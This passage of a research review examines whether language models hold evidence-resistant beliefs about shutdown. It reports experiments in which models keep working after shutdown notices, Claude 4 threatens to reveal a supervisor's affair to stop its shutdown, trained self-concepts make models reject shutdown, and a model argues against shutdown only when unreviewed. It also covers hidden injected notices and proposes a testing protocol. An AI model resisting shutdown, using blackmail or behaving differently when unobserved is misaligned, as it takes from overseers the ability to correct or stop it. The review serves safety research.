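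Both the steep fall and the slowdown were more pronounced in larger Qwen models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters). They were also more pronounced in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, that had more original training (the versions compared were trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). Three small sizes are too few to predict how current frontier models would behave, and Ji and colleagues leave open whether elasticity keeps growing with scale.

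Later training leaves a trace of its own even when its effect no longer shows in behaviour, so a pull towards the original training can't be the whole explanation. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models towards positive or negative film reviews, reversed the training until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the first round. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models changed in the repeat. If only the original training mattered, models with equal scores should have changed at the same speed.

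Huang, Chen and Dong also found that bad behaviour is as reversible as good behaviour. Models trained to give harmful answers quickly returned to normal after a little ordinary training, but became harmful again faster when re-exposed to harmful examples. In other experiments, the effects of training on uniform examples wore off faster than those of training on varied ones. Yoon and colleagues similarly found that varied wording made unlearning last longer.

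### Models trained on different writing about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original training has a lasting effect on behaviour. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text included about AI. For some models, they removed most AI-related text. For others, they added documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. For a further set, they added such documents only in a short final stage.

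All the models then went through the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tice and colleagues gave them thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor serve the developers' goals or secretly preserve the AI's own goals. The table shows how often models that had been told they were an AI chose the bad action.

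| Text about AI in the original training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 31% |
| Extra bad behaviour throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Extra bad behaviour at the end only | 74% | 48% |
| Extra good behaviour throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Extra good behaviour at the end only | 1% | 14% |

Documents about good behaviour had a lasting effect. The gap between models whose training included them throughout and models trained on ordinary web text was 36 points before post-training and 29 after. Documents about bad behaviour had a less consistent effect. After post-training, models whose training included them throughout behaved better than those trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily target behaviour that a model already represents clearly. Tice and colleagues trained each kind of model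 only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Their post-training also dealt mostly with misuse by users, not with the risks in the scenarios, and more targeted training might have removed more of the gap.

*Alignment Pretraining* at first reported that harmless further training made some of the models drift back towards their behaviour before post-training, as elasticity would predict. A larger test did not confirm this. After training on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, the finished models still made bad choices at rates close to those seen just after post-training. The paper is therefore evidence that the effects of early training can survive post-training, but not that models return to their early behaviour by themselves.

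The result doesn't refute elasticity either, because the theory predicts a weaker pull when the later dataset is larger. Post-training in this study used about 4 billion tokens, so the original training was only about 140 times larger. In the film-review experiments, 10,000 reviews might come to 3 million tokens, a millionth of TinyLlama's longest training. Ji and colleagues also trained their models directly against the earlier change, whereas programming exercises don't train a model toward any particular answer on questions about AI conduct.

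### Knowledge and disposition

Retraining tests for facts depend on the facts being independent, so that learning one invented birthday reveals nothing about another. These tests don't work for dispositions, which are general tendencies to act in some way. A model trained on a few cheerful film reviews will write cheerfully about other films too, even if it never did so before. A disposition that spreads to new cases after a little retraining may therefore be new. To show that it had persisted, a tester would have to compare how quickly it appears in models with and without the earlier training.

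A disposition can also persist without an underlying belief. For example, a model can write cheerful film reviews without having a view of the films. Tice and colleagues' models are harder to classify, because the extra documents were about what AI systems do. A model may have learned that AI systems usually behave well and predicted its own choice from that, or it may have learned the choice directly.

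A tester could try to find out whether the models' choices depend on their beliefs about other AI systems by asking what those systems would do in the same scenarios, then showing the models good evidence that the systems behave differently. If both the models' predictions and their own choices changed, the choices would seem to depend on a belief that evidence can revise. If only the predictions changed, developers could fully correct the belief without changing the behaviour.

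## What is known about beliefs concerning shutdown, and how could they be tested?

Language models sometimes keep working after receiving notice that they will be shut down. The usual cause seems to be an unfinished task, an unclear instruction or doubt about who sent the notice. No experiment has found a belief about shutdown that evidence couldn't change, but none was designed to look for one. Nobody appears to have measured how much evidence it would take to change a model's beliefs about shutdown.

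### Models that worked through a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. The models fetched each problem by running a command. Partway through the list, they learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95% of the time.

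Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. The new wording changed what Grok 4 thought it should do but gave it no evidence about whether the shutdown notice was real, so a fixed belief doesn't explain this pattern.

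In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and their team ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately after the notice. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in advance | 7% |
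| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe and replace you | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after you finish the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. A small replication published by BlueDot, which offers AI safety courses, found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of the runs with clearer prompts. Finding no resistance in 100 runs is still compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 3%.

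Gemini's reasoning did contain a possible false belief, that the notice might be part of the puzzle. Among runs where it failed to comply, it wondered about this in 33% of those without a warning and 89% of those with one. Failures were much rarer with the warning, though, so the share of all runs with both a failure and this suspicion fell from about 31% to 14%. Many of Gemini's other actions, such as trying to submit its answers early or save its results, make sense only if it took the notice seriously.

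Google DeepMind concluded that the models had misread unclear instructions and that the experiment was poor evidence of a drive to survive. A commenter on the post disagreed with the diagnosis, arguing that the models had worked out that shutdown would stop them from finishing the task. The commenter thought the clearer instruction had outweighed this reasoning, which could return wherever such an instruction was missing. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about the task was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency towards self-preservation. Both explanations involve the goal of finishing the task, and neither requires a belief that resists evidence.

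Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer too much from Palisade's results. The models would have harmed nobody by continuing to solve problems, a single study of a single task supports only narrow conclusions, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained when models were instructed to comply. The last point slightly understates the other models' resistance, since Palisade found that o4-mini still resisted in 23.4% of runs when the instruction was in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

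Thorstad also describes a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat made sense only if Claude treated the shutdown as real, so the case suggests that Claude was pursuing a goal or playing out a story, not that it had a fixed belief that no shutdown was coming.

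### Newer models and signed notices

A model might ignore a shutdown notice because it reasonably suspects that an attacker sent it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted digitally signed notices into recordings of AI agents at work, some from programming benchmarks and some from real developers' sessions. The model could have the signature checked before choosing to stop, postpone or refuse.

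They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models. In separate runs, they either removed the signature and the check or hid a notice that the agent should ignore inside a file it read.

| Model | Did not comply, developer sessions | Did not comply, terminal tasks | Did not comply, terminal tasks without a check | Stopped by hidden notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
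| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5's response to a shutdown notice seemed to depend on who sent it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost any sender. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the hidden notices and almost a quarter of the unsigned ones. On the terminal tasks, it never refused, postponed or kept working after a signed notice, though it gave no clear decision in about 6% of those tests.

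The signature can't explain all of the improvement, however. The same instructions that offered the check also told models that a shutdown request might come and how to respond. GPT-5.6 Sol verified only 7% of the notices on terminal tasks but still stopped in 99.7% of the tests.

Some models confirmed that a shutdown notice was genuine and still didn't stop. Biyani and colleagues' totals imply that on terminal tasks, models failed to comply 0.9% of the time after a successful check and about 6% of the time without one. In the developer sessions, the rates were 1.1% and 2.0%. Models chose whether to check, so the ones that did may already have been more willing to stop. In one case, Kimi verified a notice and then postponed the shutdown because its finished fix was "unsubmitted", so the delay came from a goal rather than from doubt that the notice was genuine.

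Other failures were misunderstandings. In about 18% of the failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action to say so. Kimi received a warning about its token budget that ended with an order to stop, but took it as a reason to hurry.

Doubt about the notice was the most common reason models gave for not complying on the terminal tasks, cited in 39% of failures. Most of these failures came from Qwen, and few of the doubting models used the check. Qwen failed to comply with 21.6% of notices in the first tenth of a session but only 2.9% in the last tenth, mostly because it voiced suspicion less often. This drop is inconsistent with a fixed belief that such notices are fake.

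The closest thing to a belief that withstood proof appears in about a dozen responses from the developer sessions. These were refusals that gave an invalid or unverifiable signature as the reason, although every notice had a valid signature. Some of the models may never have checked the signature, and nobody gave them further evidence.

These tests covered only what a model did after a notice arrived, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would have scored perfectly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

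### Trained-in beliefs about the self

Other researchers have deliberately given models beliefs about themselves. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) borrowed the idea from cognitive therapy that a core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to everything. They trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, all written from one such belief. They then gave the models 96 situations, each with six replies, one for each core belief in the study.

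On kinds of question the training hadn't covered, the models chose the reply matching their trained belief 31 to 41% of the time, up from 17%. The training conversations gave the model the role of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When Wu and colleagues removed that role or replaced it with a standard assistant's, 44 to 88% of the shift remained.

The belief also affected how models responded to correction. After hearing that their answer was wrong, models trained to see themselves as incapable were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop working on the problem than models trained to see themselves as capable. The result shows that a belief that doesn't mention oversight can change how a model responds to oversight, although stopping work on a problem isn't the same as accepting shutdown. Training a model to sound confident might make it slower to stop.

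It's doubtful how far these were beliefs in the sense needed here. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's general appeal in one model, measured without a specific situation, the shift fell to 6 points and no longer favoured the trained belief. Much of the effect was therefore a preference for certain replies regardless of the situation. They did not test whether contrary evidence would change the beliefs.

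Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, studied a question closer to shutdown. They trained five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, the running process or its goal. An independent model checked that the statements expressed no preferences. After this training, the models were more likely to reject a proposal to end whatever they had learned to identify with. The increase was 45 percentage points for the weights and 52 for the running process.

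The models tended to object to shutdown when it would end what they identified with. Models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would carry on elsewhere, but only 18% if an unrelated model would take over. Models that identified with the running process, which would end either way, rarely approved either plan. The statements gave the models a belief about what would count as their end, so any reluctance to end must have come from somewhere else, probably from earlier training.

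This is the best evidence so far that a factual belief can determine how a model answers a question about its own shutdown. But the models only chose between written options, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the belief would survive counterevidence or further training.

### Resistance from unrelated training data

Models can also start to resist shutdown after unrelated training. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that changed a model's behaviour in ways a reader of the data wouldn't expect. Resisting shutdown was one of eight side effects they looked for. They tested for it by sending the trained model 80 messages, most of which announced that someone was about to switch it off or replace it. Pleading, asking for a delay and requesting a backup copy all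 counted as resistance.

Ye and colleagues found hundreds of such datasets for every side effect. They showed a sample of 64 to human readers. Only eight of these had been designed to produce resistance to shutdown, but 67% of the sample produced it. The likely explanation, according to Ye and colleagues, is that training on their datasets made the model more willing to engage with these messages, which it had often answered with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Since the training data contained no evidence about shutdown, the change is better described as the loss of a verbal habit than as a new belief. Some datasets failed to produce their effect when the researchers repeated the training.

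### Setting up a test of one belief

Suppose an AI agent is partway through a programming task when it receives a notice that its operators will shut it down in ten minutes. A tester wants to know whether the agent's credence that the notice is genuine responds to evidence as it should.

The tester first needs a control statement with nothing at stake for the agent, such as "this notice that an unused server will shut down is genuine". This notice and the one about the agent's own shutdown should have the same format and sender, and the same records should be able to confirm both. An agent might reasonably expect more forged notices about its own shutdown, because attackers gain more by stopping a working agent than an idle server. The tester can remove this difference by stating in the instructions that 10% of past notices of each kind were genuine. If the agent then gives both statements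 a credence of about 10%, they have the same starting point.

The next step is to add evidence of known strength. Suppose a genuine notice always passes a check, such as a match with the operators' calendar, and a forged one passes by luck a quarter of the time. A pass then has a Bayes factor of 4, or about 6 decibans. The table shows how the credence should rise with successive passes if the checks come from separate systems. It also shows what the credence should be if all the results come through one person and the agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a forger would have faked them all.

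| Checks passed | Separate sources | One source that may have faked them all | Belief that ignores evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 27% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 97% | 31% | 10% |

The tester should include irrelevant facts, such as the minute the notice arrived, and run some trials in which checks fail. Otherwise, a model that believed every notice after seeing any extra text would look like a good reasoner. The model should also be allowed to reason in writing before it answers, since some models badly misjudged evidence about coin tosses when they answered immediately.

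A simple ratio then shows how much of the evidence the agent used:

uptake = (log-odds after − log-odds before) ÷ decibans of evidence supplied

An ideal reasoner has an uptake of 1. Suppose the agent's uptake is close to 1 for the unused server but only 1/12 for its own shutdown. The tester must then decide how much evidence the agent could realistically receive. A valid signature might provide 30 decibans if one forger in a thousand has stolen the key, and three more checks would add 18. With an uptake of 1/12, these 48 decibans would move the agent's log-odds by only 4, raising its credence from 10% to 22%, while an ideal reasoner would end above 99.9%. If the setting allows no more than 48 decibans, evidence alone will not bring this agent to believe a genuine notice.

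### Words, actions and activations

To measure the agent's stated credence, the tester can copy the conversation after each check and ask the question only in the copy, while the original continues. The agent should give its answer to a fraction of a percent, and the tester should average the answers from many copies.

Whether an agent stops is a poor measure of what it believes. It might stop out of caution with only 31% credence in a shutdown notice, or continue despite being certain of the notice. A forced choice between stopping and continuing also reveals little about motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tested a small model with a choice between "KEEP" and "STOP", and notes that choosing "KEEP" does not demonstrate that the model has a goal of preserving itself.

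A better test is to watch for an action, such as backing up work, that makes sense only if the shutdown is coming, whether or not the agent wants to be shut down. If a backup takes two minutes and a shutdown without one would destroy four minutes of work, backing up is worthwhile only when the agent's credence that the shutdown will happen is above 50%. The tester can vary the two times to find the credence on which the agent acts.

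The tester would train a probe on the model's activations to tell genuine notices from forged ones, using notices about subjects other than shutdown, such as deliveries and room changes, because a probe trained on shutdown notices might only learn to recognise talk of shutdown.

### Changing the source, the context and the weights

The tester would then repeat the sequence, delivering the same checks through different sources: the user, a search tool, the system prompt and the signature checker. The sources should be varied in the same way for the control statement, because an agent that distrusts the user should also distrust what the user says about the unused server.

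An agent that suspects a test may discount every source. One remedy is to run the trials during real work and shut the agent down when the notice is genuine. Recordings of real work may also help. When Biyani and colleagues had two models judge whether a conversation was a test, developer sessions with an inserted notice averaged 0.79, compared with 0.81 for transcripts of real use and 0.95 or more for the benchmark tasks.

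To test whether a change lasts, the tester can only check whether the agent's new credence survives several hundred more steps of the task, or the replacement of earlier text by a summary, because the agent will not remember this notice in a new conversation. A general belief, such as "messages that interrupt my work are usually attacks", could persist across conversations. To look for one, the tester could start new conversations and tell the agent in the instructions that 90% of past notices were genuine. If the agent's credence starts near 90% for notices about the unused server but stays near 10% for notices about its own shutdown, the general belief has survived.

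As a last step, the tester could make a small edit to the weights by training one copy of the model on a few thousand varied documents about how operators sign and send shutdown notices, and another on matching documents about unused servers. False beliefs implanted this way usually took hold within 10,000 documents, so if a true belief needed vastly more, the model would be unusually resistant to it. The tester would then need to repeat all the earlier readings on new notices, in case the training had changed only what the model said.

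An edit might also hide a tendency to resist shutdown without removing it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a method that could help detect this. They trained a model to argue against its own shutdown only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard techniques for tricking a model into revealing hidden behaviour did not distinguish it from a control model without the behaviour. But when they trained both models on open examples of the behaviour and updated only 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster. Updating too many parameters erased the difference. The method detects a behaviour, not the belief behind it, so it would complement the other readings.

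### What the results would mean

The table sets out the main patterns, assuming that the control statement responds normally to evidence from trusted sources.

| Explanation | Stated credence | Backups and probe | What gets the agent to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectively unrevisable belief | Stays low with every source | Stay low | No realistic evidence, correction or retraining |
| Distrust of the source | Rises only with a trusted source | Rise only with a trusted source | Confirmation from a trusted source |
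| Compliance in words only | Rises | Stay low | Evidence that also changes the other readings, if any exists |
| Misread instruction | Rises | Rise | A clearer instruction |
| A goal that belief in the notice doesn't explain | Rises | Rise | A change in what the agent stands to lose |

If the agent's credence in the control statement doesn't change either, the agent may be bad at using this kind of evidence on any subject. If its credence in the notice stays low through every conversation but rises after the small edit, the belief resists revision only in conversation. An agent might also stop without ever believing the notice, which would reassure its operators but leave the belief in place.

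The agent's backup behavior could fail to match its stated credence for an innocent reason. For instance, the agent might have forgotten how to make a backup. The tester should therefore confirm that it backs up its work when the unused server holds the files and the notice about that server is clearly genuine. The probe helps only if it is accurate on those control cases.

One clear instruction can't show whether an agent resisted shutdown because it misread its earlier instructions or because it had a goal, since an instruction can outweigh a goal without removing it. The tester could hold the agent's credence steady and vary how much work remains. If the agent stops readily once the task is finished, as all three models did in Google DeepMind's experiment, it was probably trying to complete the task. If it still refuses when no work remains, it must have another reason.

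That reason could be a different belief. The models that Hao and Ho trained to identify with their weights would accept that the notice was genuine but object until they learned that an identical copy would continue. An agent might also believe that its shutdown would harm someone. Fortune (2026) describes University of California experiments in which models acted to preserve other models, perhaps out of a general aversion to harming other agents. The tester could change these beliefs one at a time, by promising that a copy will continue or showing that nobody depends on the agent, and see whether it still refuses. Because no tester can try every belief, a refusal that persists through all of these changes would make an independent goal more likely but would not prove it.
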